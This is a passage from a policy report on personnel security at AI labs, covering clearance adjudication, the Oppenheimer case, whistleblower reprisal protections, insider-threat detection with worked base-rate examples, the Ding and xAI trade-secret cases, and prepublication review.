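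The handling error is the easy part to judge, because the facts match a mitigating condition almost word for word. The error was inadvertent, she reported it promptly, there is no sign that anyone misused the design, and she hasn't done it again.

Her family ties are a harder issue. She can't call the contact casual or infrequent, and the connection to China counts heavily against her. In her favour, she has deep ties in the United States and has reported her foreign contacts in full. The adjudicator would probably spend longest on her brother, whose employer could put pressure on him. That relationship matters more than her mistake, even though she can't change it. The Defense Department's appeal board has said that applicants with relatives in hostile countries face a very heavy burden. An adjudicator could reasonably refuse her, or approve her on condition that she reports all contact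 with her brother.

Suppose Wen had instead sent the slide on purpose, because she thought the design was dangerous and wanted an expert's opinion. Motive is one of the nine general factors, so the adjudicator could take her good faith into account. But none of the mitigating conditions for mishandling information mentions good faith. She would do better to argue that her employer's instructions were unclear, which is a mitigating condition. A lab that copied this guideline unchanged would have no specific provision for unauthorised disclosures made in good faith.

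### Speed, error and bias

Clearance denials are uncommon. In ODNI's reports to Congress in the 2010s, denial rates ranged from under 1% at some intelligence agencies to more than 5% at others, while revocation rates mostly stayed below 1%. These figures understate how many people the system turns away, because some people withdraw their applications and others never apply. They also can't show whether the denials were correct. An agency eventually learns about some of the spies it cleared, but it almost never finds out that someone it denied would have been trustworthy.

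At the end of 2024, a top secret clearance took about eight months from application to decision. In March 2026, an industry representative complained to NISPPAC (2026), a committee that advises the government on contractor security, that adjudication times were rising, and asked DCSA to explain why. Eight months would be a long time to deny a new researcher access to a model that may be replaced within a year.

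A DCSA official said in June that AI was cutting some background checks from months to hours. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency wants AI to make many tiny decisions and pass the results to a human. That may work well for matching records, but *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (Sternstein, 2026) found it riskier for judging relationships. Experts warned that software that misclassified a research partnership could miss real espionage unless people made the final decision.

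The government has also largely replaced periodic reinvestigation with continuous vetting. It used to re-examine people with top secret clearances about every five years and those with secret clearances every ten. Automated checks now look for new arrests, debts and other warning signs throughout a person's career. Continuous vetting is different from monitoring what staff do on an employer's computers. The government also still asks people about their lives. In 2026, DCSA began requiring all contractor staff under continuous vetting to submit an updated questionnaire every five years, according to Executive Gov.

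Common guidelines haven't made the system uniform. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, estimated that 87% of about 3,500 investigative reports that defence adjudicators had used to decide on clearances lacked at least one required document. In 2014 GAO found that agencies were applying the revocation process inconsistently and recommended a review, and ODNI agreed. In July 2026 GAO again urged ODNI to act on personnel vetting (Jamison, 2026, *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges*). Bureaucracy Times' *The Review ODNI Agreed to in 2014 Is Still Not Done* (2026) reports that the 2014 recommendations were still open that October.

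The best evidence of bias comes from rules that the government later abandoned. From the early 1950s, officials treated homosexuality as a security risk and forced thousands of people out of federal jobs. Clinton's 1995 order ended the refusal of clearances because of sexual orientation. The State Department long barred some diplomats with clearances from working on particular countries, and Asian American staff complained that these restrictions fell on them because of their ancestry. Andy Kim, now a senator, learned while working there that he could not work on Korean affairs. The department lifted the last restrictions in 2023. ODNI's reports on denials gave no breakdown by race or ancestry, so it is hard to tell how much bias remains in ordinary clearance decisions. A lab that vets its staff should record denials by race and ancestry from the start.

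### The Oppenheimer case

In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US nuclear weapons programme, revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In 1949 a committee of scientists he chaired had advised the Commission against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In January 1950 President Truman ordered the work to go ahead, and many of the bomb's supporters never forgave Oppenheimer.

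J. Robert Oppenheimer's record did raise real security concerns. Many of his friends and relatives in the 1930s were Communists. In 1943 he lied to army security officers about a friend, Haakon Chevalier, who had told him of a way to pass information to the Soviet Union. But the government knew most of this when the Atomic Energy Commission cleared him in 1947.

By late 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission had a new chairman, Lewis Strauss, who disliked Oppenheimer, and William Borden, a former congressional aide, had written to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. In December the Commission sent Oppenheimer a letter of charges that listed his opposition to the hydrogen bomb alongside his old associations.

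The hearing took about four weeks in April and May 1954. The FBI had tapped Oppenheimer's phone and passed reports of his conversations with his lawyers to Strauss. The Commission's lawyer drew on classified documents that Oppenheimer's lawyers, who had no clearances, could not see. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, told the board that the charges could be read as putting a man on trial for holding strong opinions. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The Commission upheld the result by four votes to one on 29 June, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. It cited his character and associations, and denied that his views on the bomb had played a part.

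In December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision. She found that the Commission had broken its own rules, and that its leaders had seemed more interested in discrediting Oppenheimer in the debate over nuclear weapons than in protecting secrets. She did not decide whether he should have kept his clearance. The Department of Energy, which inherited the Commission's weapons work, now uses the SEAD 4 guidelines to decide who gets access to classified matter and special nuclear material.

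Oppenheimer's case is more useful to labs than that of a critic with a spotless record, because he had lied to security officers, which would also be a serious problem under today's guideline on personal conduct. Most people who have worked with secrets long enough have something damaging in their file, and an employer that wants to remove a critic can usually find it. A lab that opens a security case against a critic should therefore have to say when it first learned of the conduct and how it handled similar conduct by staff who hadn't criticised anything.

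### The ban on reprisals

In 2012, President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 19, the first presidential ban across the government on using security clearances to punish whistleblowers. Congress put a similar ban into law in 2014, at 50 U.S.C. 3341(j), and later extended it to contractors' staff. The law protects employees who report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a specific danger to public safety, among other things, but only if they report to an approved recipient, such as an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, and not to a newspaper.

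An employee who suspects a reprisal can complain within the agency and then ask for a review by a panel of three inspectors general. The employee must show that the disclosure contributed to the decision. The agency can still win by showing that it would have made the same decision anyway, and reviewers must defer heavily to its assessment of the security threat. The statute doesn't let courts review the merits of the decision, so it leaves *Egan* largely intact.

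The little evidence available suggests that these protections work badly. In 2018 The Daily Beast reported on an unfinished review in which staff of the intelligence agencies' inspector general looked at 190 complaints of reprisal at six agencies, not all of them about clearances. The agencies had found for the whistleblower once, in a case that took 742 days. Many of the complaints were presumably weak, but it is hard to believe that the other 189 all were.

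In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence revoked 37 people's clearances and announced it on X, accusing the whole group of politicising intelligence. One of them was Harry Hannah, who had worked in intelligence for 41 years. The Steady State and Hannah (2026) write in *Purged by Tweet* that he received no warning, interview or specific allegation, and learned of the decision from a friend. This is Hannah's side of the story, but if it is accurate, the government skipped the steps that are supposed to come before a revocation.

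### What a lab can borrow

A private lab can't and shouldn't copy the whole system. An employer that questioned staff about their drinking, sexual behaviour and psychiatric history would soon run into privacy and disability law. A government can reasonably ask for allegiance to the country, but a lab that demanded loyalty to the company would screen out the people most likely to report its mistakes. The rule that doubts are resolved in favour of security makes sense for deciding who can copy a model's weights, but not for deciding who may send a colleague's safety argument to a reviewer.

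The largest difference concerns foreign nationals. Just Security cites an estimate that in 2023 about 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or had studied abroad. Some have since become citizens, but a strict clearance requirement would exclude the rest. In a brief for the Quincy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank, Simon (2026) argues that excluding people by nationality is self-defeating because it sends talent elsewhere and speeds up China's research. The Federation of American Scientists points out that a researcher whom officials turn down for a government grant can still take the idea to another funder. A researcher whom a lab pushes out can likewise take ideas elsewhere.

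Export law already makes labs think about nationality. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its own foreign staff lost access too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

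Just Security proposes scaling the vetting to the access. Most staff would be checked only for immigration status and against government watch lists. People who query unreleased models, or test them for dangerous biological or cyber abilities, would also answer questions about regular travel, business ties and continuing contacts abroad. The few who could move weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face something close to SEAD 4. This is sensible, though the middle group includes many of a lab's own safety testers, who would face more scrutiny than colleagues who build products. The lab should explain to these testers that the extra scrutiny is due to their access.

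Whether the government should run this vetting is a harder question. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that competition leads labs to underinvest in security, since a company that spends heavily on it falls behind rivals that don't. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) call for the federal government to treat lab security as a national responsibility. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the government to help screen staff at the most advanced data centres.

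The government also has intelligence files that no employer can see, and state law limits the checks a lab can do alone. In California, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background must tell the person in writing, get their authorisation and let them request the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate could request a counterintelligence assessment that they should not see.

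In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave agencies 120 days to develop security partnerships with willing companies, which may include help with personnel vetting. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation about access. That would avoid the disclosure problem, but it would put employees in William Greene's position, unable to answer allegations because they haven't been told what they are.

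Compulsory clearances would be worse. The National Security Agency is considering them for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, according to a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. One source said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if it were classified. Clearances would also give officials power over critics of government policy, and *Egan* would hinder outside review of how they used it.

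The government's advice is useful when deciding whom to trust among the few people who can reach weights or disable safeguards, but the lab should make the decision itself. Without waiting for a statute, it can give staff much of the protection that defence contractors' employees get: a written statement of the concern, time to reply, and an appeal to someone outside both the security team and the employee's own management. If the government won't let the lab describe the evidence, the lab can move the person off the sensitive system and continue to employ them. It shouldn't dismiss anyone based on a recommendation that nobody at the company can check.

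## Detecting harmful insiders without treating critics as threats

Most vetting happens before a lab gives someone access, but an insider-threat programme continues afterwards, monitoring what staff do and investigating anything suspicious. The programme is meant to catch the few people who would steal from the lab, but it can easily catch people who complain instead. This risk comes partly from how researchers have studied spies and saboteurs and partly from how governments define a threat.

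### Studies of past insiders

CERT, a division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has collected insider cases from court records, press reports and interviews since 2001, and had more than 700 by 2012. CERT and the US Secret Service examined 49 cases of computer sabotage in critical infrastructure and found that 85% of the insiders had held a grievance beforehand, usually about work. Grievance plays a smaller part in CERT's cases of intellectual property theft. People who steal intellectual property usually take material they worked on themselves and often feel that it belongs to them. They tend to take it within about a month of resigning, when leaving for a new job or to start their own company.

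In a 2017 report for PERSEREC, the US defence department's personnel security research centre, Katherine Herbig used published sources to compare 209 Americans who had committed espionage-related offences since 1947. After 1990, money became less important as a motive and divided loyalties more so. Herbig counts leaks as one of five types of espionage, along with classic spying and the theft of trade secrets for a foreign government.

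Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, describe a widely used model with four elements that tries to explain how an employee becomes a danger. A person arrives with predispositions, such as a psychiatric condition, risky contacts or a history of breaking rules, and then comes under stress at home, at work or over money. The person starts behaving in ways that worry colleagues, and the organisation responds badly, by ignoring the signs or overreacting. The risk rises as these factors accumulate, but very few employees show all of them, and a good response can stop someone from becoming a danger.

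The model's figures come from several studies. Of 24 convicted American spies, 20 had trouble with alcohol. In another study, 92% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor review, before they gave protected information to a foreign government. In a study of attacks on computer systems, four fifths of the offenders had already come to their employer's attention for problems such as arguments, absences or security violations. In 31% of attacks in the financial sector, someone else, most often a coworker, knew about the plan.

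Employers can also make things worse. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost his job for monitoring executives' messages. Several years later he hacked the company, and said he did it because its security staff had been rude to him and humiliated him.

In 2014, Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security, drew ten lessons from serious insider-threat failures. One is that colleagues often see warning signs and explain them away. Bruce Ivins, the army scientist whom the FBI blames for the 2001 anthrax letters, had emailed a colleague about his own paranoid and delusional thoughts, yet he kept his access to anthrax. Bunn and Sagan also warn against relying on background checks or assuming that staff follow security rules. They recommend complaint procedures that employees trust, because disgruntled staff are a risk and listening to them takes little effort.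 An AI lab that handles its critics' complaints properly therefore also improves its security.

### What studies of offenders can't show

These studies examine offenders who had already been caught, and most have no comparison group. The 92% figure is of little use without knowing how many honest employees also had a poor review or a quarrel with a colleague. If 60% of them had (an invented figure), a bad experience at work would multiply the odds that someone was a spy by 0.92/0.60, or about 1.5. If one employee in 1,000 is a spy, the rate among those with a bad experience would be about 1.5 in 1,000.

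Thieves who never attracted attention are missing from the data, and they may well be the most careful ones. An investigator who already knows that somebody was a spy will also find warning signs in almost any life. Martin and Mercer write that many established practices in personnel security have only a limited basis in evidence. Shaw and Sellers nevertheless state that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts," which nobody could establish from case files of offenders alone.

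The studies also combine very different kinds of conduct. The evidence that grievance is a warning sign is much stronger for sabotage than for theft, but labs mostly fear theft.

### Why the programmes catch critics

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of classified documents. The following year President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which requires agencies that use classified networks to run insider-threat programmes. The government extended the requirement to defence contractors in 2016. The national policy that followed the order in November 2012 lists espionage, terrorism and unauthorised disclosure together as forms of insider threat.

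The Defense Department definition that Shaw and Sellers use has a similar list. They group Manning and Edward Snowden with Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, who sold secrets to Moscow, and with two men who shot their colleagues. A single list is reasonable for assessing damage but works badly for detection, because it encourages investigators to look for the same signs in people who have little in common.

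A safety researcher at a lab might have previously worked at METR, argued with a manager about releasing a model, received a poor review as a result, and often travelled to workshops abroad. On Shaw and Sellers's critical path, that could count as a risky contact, a conflict at work, a source of stress and a suspicious travel history. They say that earlier contact with a risky group can count even if it was part of someone's job. The groups they have in mind are hackers, WikiLeaks and foreign intelligence services, but they leave each organisation to decide which groups are risky. A lab that put safety nonprofits on its list would be treating relevant experience as a warning sign.

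Executive Order 13587 bars US federal insider-threat programmes from seeking to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower law protects. This rule is hard to put into practice. In April 2014 Senator Charles Grassley told the Senate that the head of the FBI's programme had proposed that whistleblowers register so that the programme would know to avoid them. A register would not protect an employee who is still deciding whether to report, and everyone on it would lose their anonymity.

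Nobody seems to have published a test of how often insider-threat programmes wrongly flag whistleblowers as thieves. A lab can avoid much of this problem by keeping criticism, complaints and ordinary professional contacts off its list of warning signs. Doing so would make it only slightly worse at catching thieves, because grievance is weakly linked to theft.

### Three thieves among 3,000 staff

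Even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms when thieves are rare. The following numbers are invented. A lab has 3,000 staff, three of whom are stealing from it. Its monitoring system flags 90% of thieves and 2% of honest employees, which would be an impressive performance. The probability that a flagged person is a thief is

$$\frac{0.90 \times 3}{0.90 \times 3 + 0.02 \times 2{,}997} = \frac{2.7}{62.6} \approx 4\%$$

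The lab gets about three true alerts and 60 false ones. To make half of its alerts correct, it would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.09%, flagging fewer than one honest employee in 1,000.

Now suppose that 60 of the honest staff are outspoken critics, and that the system flags 20% of them because it treats complaints, conflicts and outside contacts as warning signs. About 12 critics would come under suspicion for three thieves.

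Investigators normally check an alert before acting on it. The table compares two kinds of check. In the first, they examine the person again, with the same error rates as before. In the second, they check whether protected files have left the lab, a test that critics are no more likely to fail than anyone else.

| Group | Number of staff | Flagged at first | Still flagged after a second look at the person | Still flagged after a check of the files |
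|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves | 3 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Outspoken critics | 60 | 12 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Other staff | 2,937 | 58.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A second review of the person clears nearly all staff who are neither critics nor thieves, but leaves as many critics as thieves under suspicion. This generously assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently. The result will be worse if investigators read the same complaints twice. If the second check examines the files instead, thieves outnumber critics by about ten to one among those still under suspicion.

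Critics who share drafts with outsiders would fail a check of the files more often than assumed in the table. But the question would then be what a particular document contained, which the lab can determine.

### Controls that apply to everyone

Some controls apply equally to a lab's critics and its chief executive's closest allies because they don't involve judging people. A lab can let most researchers use a model through an internal service without letting them open the file that contains its weights. It can require a second person to approve any access to that file, so that a thief needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. It can also limit how much data leaves its servers and send its logs to a separate system, where the people whose activity they record can't alter them.

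Anthropic said in May 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to model weights and had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. OpenAI described similar measures in 2024, including requiring several people to approve access and allowing outbound traffic only to a fixed list of destinations. These are the companies' own accounts. Earlier in May 2025, Anthropic had narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders who already had access to systems that process weights, a group that includes some of the people best placed to steal them.

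Limits on the speed of outbound data work well for model weights because the files are so large. At a hypothetical limit of one megabyte per second, a four-terabyte file would take 46 days to send, which gives the security team plenty of time to notice. The same limit would not protect a 200-character description of a training method, which could be sent in a fifth of a millisecond.

Hardly anyone needs a personal copy of the weights, but staff have to copy, discuss and rewrite ideas all day to do their jobs. A lab can restrict who hears about an idea, but this is much more intrusive than restricting who can copy the weights. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted some projects this way, allowing staff to discuss them only with colleagues who had been approved to know about them. These restrictions have the same drawback for safety reviewers as RAND's compartments.

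When a lab keeps logs on everyone, a manager can use records meant for catching thieves to find out who has been talking to a reporter. The lab should therefore require a written reason and a second person's approval before anyone searches an individual employee's records. The same records can also clear a critic wrongly accused of a leak.

### How Google missed Linwei Ding

Google had most of the usual monitoring when Linwei Ding, an engineer who worked on software for its AI data centres, began stealing from it. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), Google logged file transfers, restricted access to sensitive documents, and flagged employees whose badge and network connection were in different places.

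Ding started uploading confidential files to a personal Google account on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year. He copied material into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. According to The Wire China's reporting on the trial, this removed details that Google's software used to spot suspicious transfers, such as a document's author and original folder. The tool that tracked uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day. By December 2023 Ding had taken more than 14,000 pages.

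That month, Google noticed 66 more recent uploads. On 8 December an investigator spoke to Ding by video, unaware that Ding was in China and was raising money for his own company. Ding said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted all confidential material, and the investigator closed the case.

Three weeks later, someone outside Google told the company that Ding had given a presentation in Beijing as the head of a start-up. Google then searched his earlier activity and found the rest of the uploads. Camera footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China. According to The Wire China, the employee was Ding's intern, who told the court that colleagues often did this for each other after Google ordered staff back to the office. Google had not noticed that Ding's laptop and badge were on different continents. The case illustrates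 Bunn and Sagan's warning against assuming that staff follow the rules.

On 8 December, Google could have discovered the main theft by searching Ding's upload history, because it already had the logs. It could also have stopped him in 2022 by blocking unapproved transfers from work laptops to personal storage. Neither measure required judging Ding's loyalty or state of mind. A system that looked for grievances might well have missed him, since he seems to have been ambitious rather than angry. Google depended on a tip, and a company that makes people afraid to speak up will receive fewer tips.

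In January 2026, Ding was convicted of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August because the evidence did not show that Ding meant or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria as finding no sign at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

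The trade-secret convictions stand. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

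Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble." Google still took 19 months to discover it. A careful thief who avoided investor events might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### xAI's cases and others from 2026

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, one of its first 20 or so engineers. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that on 25 July Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage, after renaming and compressing them, and deleted his browser history and system logs. That day he received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares. He resigned three days later, after accepting a job at OpenAI. According to xAI, Li admitted copying the files in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present.

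These are one side's allegations. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* recounts that a court temporarily barred Li from working at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that its material was deleted, and that OpenAI withdrew its offer. In September 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* reported that Li also faced a criminal investigation, and that his lawyer was worried that complying with the order could incriminate him.

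If xAI's account is right, looking for unhappy employees would probably not have helped. xAI had arranged Li's second share sale because it valued him and wanted to keep him. The timing fits CERT's pattern of theft shortly before resignation, but xAI could not have responded by watching him more closely if it didn't know he was leaving. Blocking copies to personal storage would have worked even without advance warning. xAI lists background checks, security training and disk encryption among its safeguards, but no such block. Narrower access would also have limited the damage, since Li's job covered every part of the company's technology.

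Other incidents from 2026 are less instructive. Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets in July, and the case had only just begun when Stanciuc (2026) reported it in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. In April, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading labs. Toner describes this as a cyber breach, so monitoring the labs' own staff would not have prevented it.

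Suing the company that hires a suspected thief has not worked so far. xAI claimed that OpenAI had encouraged Li and others to bring xAI's secrets with them. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 and again in June, the second time without letting xAI amend its complaint. She found that xAI had alleged, at most, that OpenAI passively received information. xAI gave notice of an appeal in July.

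The restraining order against Li had also made that suit harder to win. Because he never started work at OpenAI, xAI had no basis for claiming that OpenAI used anything he took. Beck Reed Riden points out that use would be hard to prove even if a former employee had started the new job, because developers can't fully explain how their models work, let alone trace one ability to one stolen file. A lab can't count on a court to undo the theft of a method, so it makes more sense to spend money on preventing the copying.

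## Clearing a document for outside readers

Blocking copies to personal storage would stop a thief like Ding, but it would also stop a researcher who wants an outside expert to read a draft. A lab that does this needs an approved way to send documents out. US intelligence agencies have had one, called prepublication review, for half a century. Officials check a text for protected information before its author may show it to outsiders.

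### Who must submit, and what reviewers may cut

Since July 2024 a single directive has covered all the US intelligence agencies. It requires anyone who has had access to classified intelligence to submit for review, for life, any personal writing that an informed colleague might reasonably think contains or derives from such intelligence, even a novel or a CV. Some staff took this to mean they had to submit everything. ODNI's *Clarification of Requirement Included in Intelligence Community Directive 711* states that they needn't submit a text if they have a factual basis for believing that a reasonable, informed professional would consider it unclassified.

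The directive counts showing a draft to even one peer reviewer, co-author or lawyer as disclosure, so the government treats emailing a draft to a friend for comments much like publishing it. The CIA's *Keeping Secrets Safe* also includes family members, but it exempts writing about gardening and wine tasting.

Reviewers are supposed to cut only classified information. In 1998 Hedley, then chair of the CIA's review board, wrote in *Secrets, Free Speech, and Fig Leaves* that the agency could not refuse permission to publish a text for being embarrassing, critical or wrong. Reviewers also suggested alternative wording, and an author could usually keep the point of a passage. Current employees had less freedom. They submitted their work through their own managers, and the CIA could refuse anything that might impair their job performance or damage foreign relations.

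Agencies now aim to answer within 30 working days, or 90 days for a book. An agency that misses these targets only has to explain the delay and send updates. Agencies must send one written response that marks every passage the author has to change, and keep a record of their reasons. An author has 60 working days to appeal, and the official who decides the appeal can't be the one who made the original decision. An agency may not punish an author for publishing what it approved.

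### Marchetti, Snepp and Edgar

Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer, wanted to publish a book about the agency. In 1972 a federal appeals court held that the CIA could enforce the secrecy agreement he had signed and review his manuscript. The court limited the CIA to cutting classified information that was not already public, and expected it to respond within 30 days. The book came out in 1974 with blank spaces where the CIA had made cuts.

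Frank Snepp, another former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government did not claim in court that the book revealed any classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court nevertheless made him give up his profits and called the agreement a reasonable way to protect secrets. It decided the case without oral argument.

In *Timothy Edgar v. Avril Haines*, five former officials and service members challenged the whole system, arguing that the rules were vague, gave reviewers too much discretion and set no firm deadlines. A federal appeals court ruled against them in June 2021. Judge Niemeyer (2021) compared the process to a funnel, in which many texts go in and reviewers cut only a little. He accepted that a slow review could hold back speech until only historians cared about it. But because the plaintiffs were challenging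 the rules in general, he reasoned, a few late reviews of books were not enough to make the rules unconstitutional. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2022 (Unredacted, 2022).

A lab's employees couldn't even bring this claim, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers. Apart from whistleblower law, they depend mostly on their contracts and the lab's rules. In light of *Snepp*, a lab should also decide in advance whether it will punish someone for skipping the check when the document contained nothing secret.

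### Delay, vague rules and favoured authors

The CIA's reviewers received 43 submissions in 1977 and more than 8,400 in 2015, according to agency documents cited in *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (Edgar, Immerman and colleagues, 2019). The number grew partly because agencies kept widening the rules on who must submit material and what they must submit. In 1983 the review board's chairman told Congress that the average review took 13 days. In a later draft report, the CIA's inspector general projected that reviewing a book would take more than a year.

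One former intelligence officer waited more than seven months for the Pentagon to decide an appeal about a single sentence. Timothy Edgar, the lead plaintiff, disagreed with some of the cuts to his book but didn't appeal, because he feared more delay and wanted to stay on good terms with the reviewers. The number of appeals is therefore a poor measure of the quality of decisions. Hedley reported only three appeals in about 600 reviews and took this as a sign of success, but some authors may have given up. Richard Immerman, another plaintiff, did appeal and was able to publish roughly 80% of what reviewers had first cut from his book.

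Reviewers also disagree about what is secret. The US Army cleared a memoir by Anthony Shaffer, a reserve officer, with modest changes. Months later, the Defense Intelligence Agency consulted other agencies and decided that about 250 passages had to be removed. According to Edgar and colleagues, one of the cuts was the name of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps.

Senior officials seem to get faster reviews. The Intercept (2019) reported that Hillary Clinton's memoir was reviewed in seven weeks and former FBI director James Comey's in eight, and that emails showed superiors pressing reviewers to hurry. These times are not fully comparable with the year the CIA takes to review an average book, because different agencies handle different authors, but the emails are stronger evidence of preferential treatment.

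John Bolton's seniority as a former national security adviser did not protect his book, which criticised President Trump, from delays in prepublication review. Just Security's *The New Intelligence Community Directive on Prepublication Review* describes how a career official spent hundreds of hours on the manuscript with a colleague and concluded that it no longer contained classified information. White House officials told her not to issue a decision, and a political appointee with no experience of such reviews began a second one. Because there was no binding deadline, they could delay the book without identifying any classified information in it.

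### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

In the late 1970s academics began publishing powerful methods of encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, worried that their papers would help foreign governments. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended a trial of voluntary review. Authors would send their manuscripts to the NSA. If the agency saw a danger, it would ask for changes and explain why as far as secrecy allowed. An advisory committee could consider disputes, but authors would remain free to publish. George Davida, a computer scientist in the study group, dissented. The government had briefly put a secrecy order on one of his inventions in 1978, and he saw no need for any restraint.

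By most accounts the NSA objected to few of the papers it received, and open research on cryptography kept growing. The arrangement had an advantage over compulsory review because the agency had to persuade authors instead of making them wait.

In 1989, the NSA objected to a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, who worked at Xerox, and Xerox agreed not to publish it. But an outside reviewer already had a copy and gave it to John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it online. A lab that sends drafts to outsiders runs the same risk of a leak, so it needs an agreement with each reader before sending the draft.

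### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Their work was not classified. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, whether the journals *Science* and *Nature* should publish it.

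That autumn the board unanimously recommended publishing the general findings without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It wanted the full version shared privately with public health officials and researchers who had a good reason to see it. Nobody managed to set up a workable way to do this, partly because of export controls and freedom-of-information law.

In March 2012 the board met again to consider revised papers and hear from both researchers. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's. Fouchier had clarified that his virus did not kill the ferrets that caught it through the air. The majority also thought that the details would not immediately enable misuse, and that knowing the mutations could help health agencies watch for dangerous strains. Michael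 Osterholm, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the meeting had been set up to favour publication. Both papers appeared within three months.

The reversal suggests that reviewers should speak to the author before they cut anything. It also shows that a plan to share details privately is of little use unless the list of approved readers already exists. The first decision may still have been right, because the board had a different text and more information the second time.

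### What labs have published about their own rules

Frontier labs say little about how they decide what their researchers may publish. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally doesn't publish research that makes AI more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. That policy covers subject matter but doesn't specify who approves a draft or how long approval takes.

The most detailed account of a lab's internal process comes from the Financial Times, which interviewed current and former researchers and reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic faced a six-month embargo, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper should be published. One former researcher said the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a rival.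 A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security flaws, and Google says it publishes hundreds of papers a year.

There are similar complaints about OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune in 2024 that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was fit to publish about the risks of advanced AI. WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become reluctant to release research on AI's economic harms, and that at least two economic researchers had left partly for this reason. OpenAI disputed that account. These are mostly former employees' views, but they describe a problem the agencies also have, where reviewers use a rule meant to protect an institution's secrets to protect its reputation.

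No frontier lab appears to publish a rule for informal feedback on drafts, although the disputes have arisen over such feedback. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that policies for the Hugging Face investigation were "being developed in real time." They say that Balesni, who was working on commitments between companies, kept his managers informed. They ask OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

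OpenAI says the three broke clear policies, but outsiders can't judge this without seeing the policies. OpenAI could publish its rules for sharing drafts and still keep its secrets, since it would only have to state who gives permission and how. If the rules were as clear as the company says, publishing them would also help its case.

### A procedure for a lab

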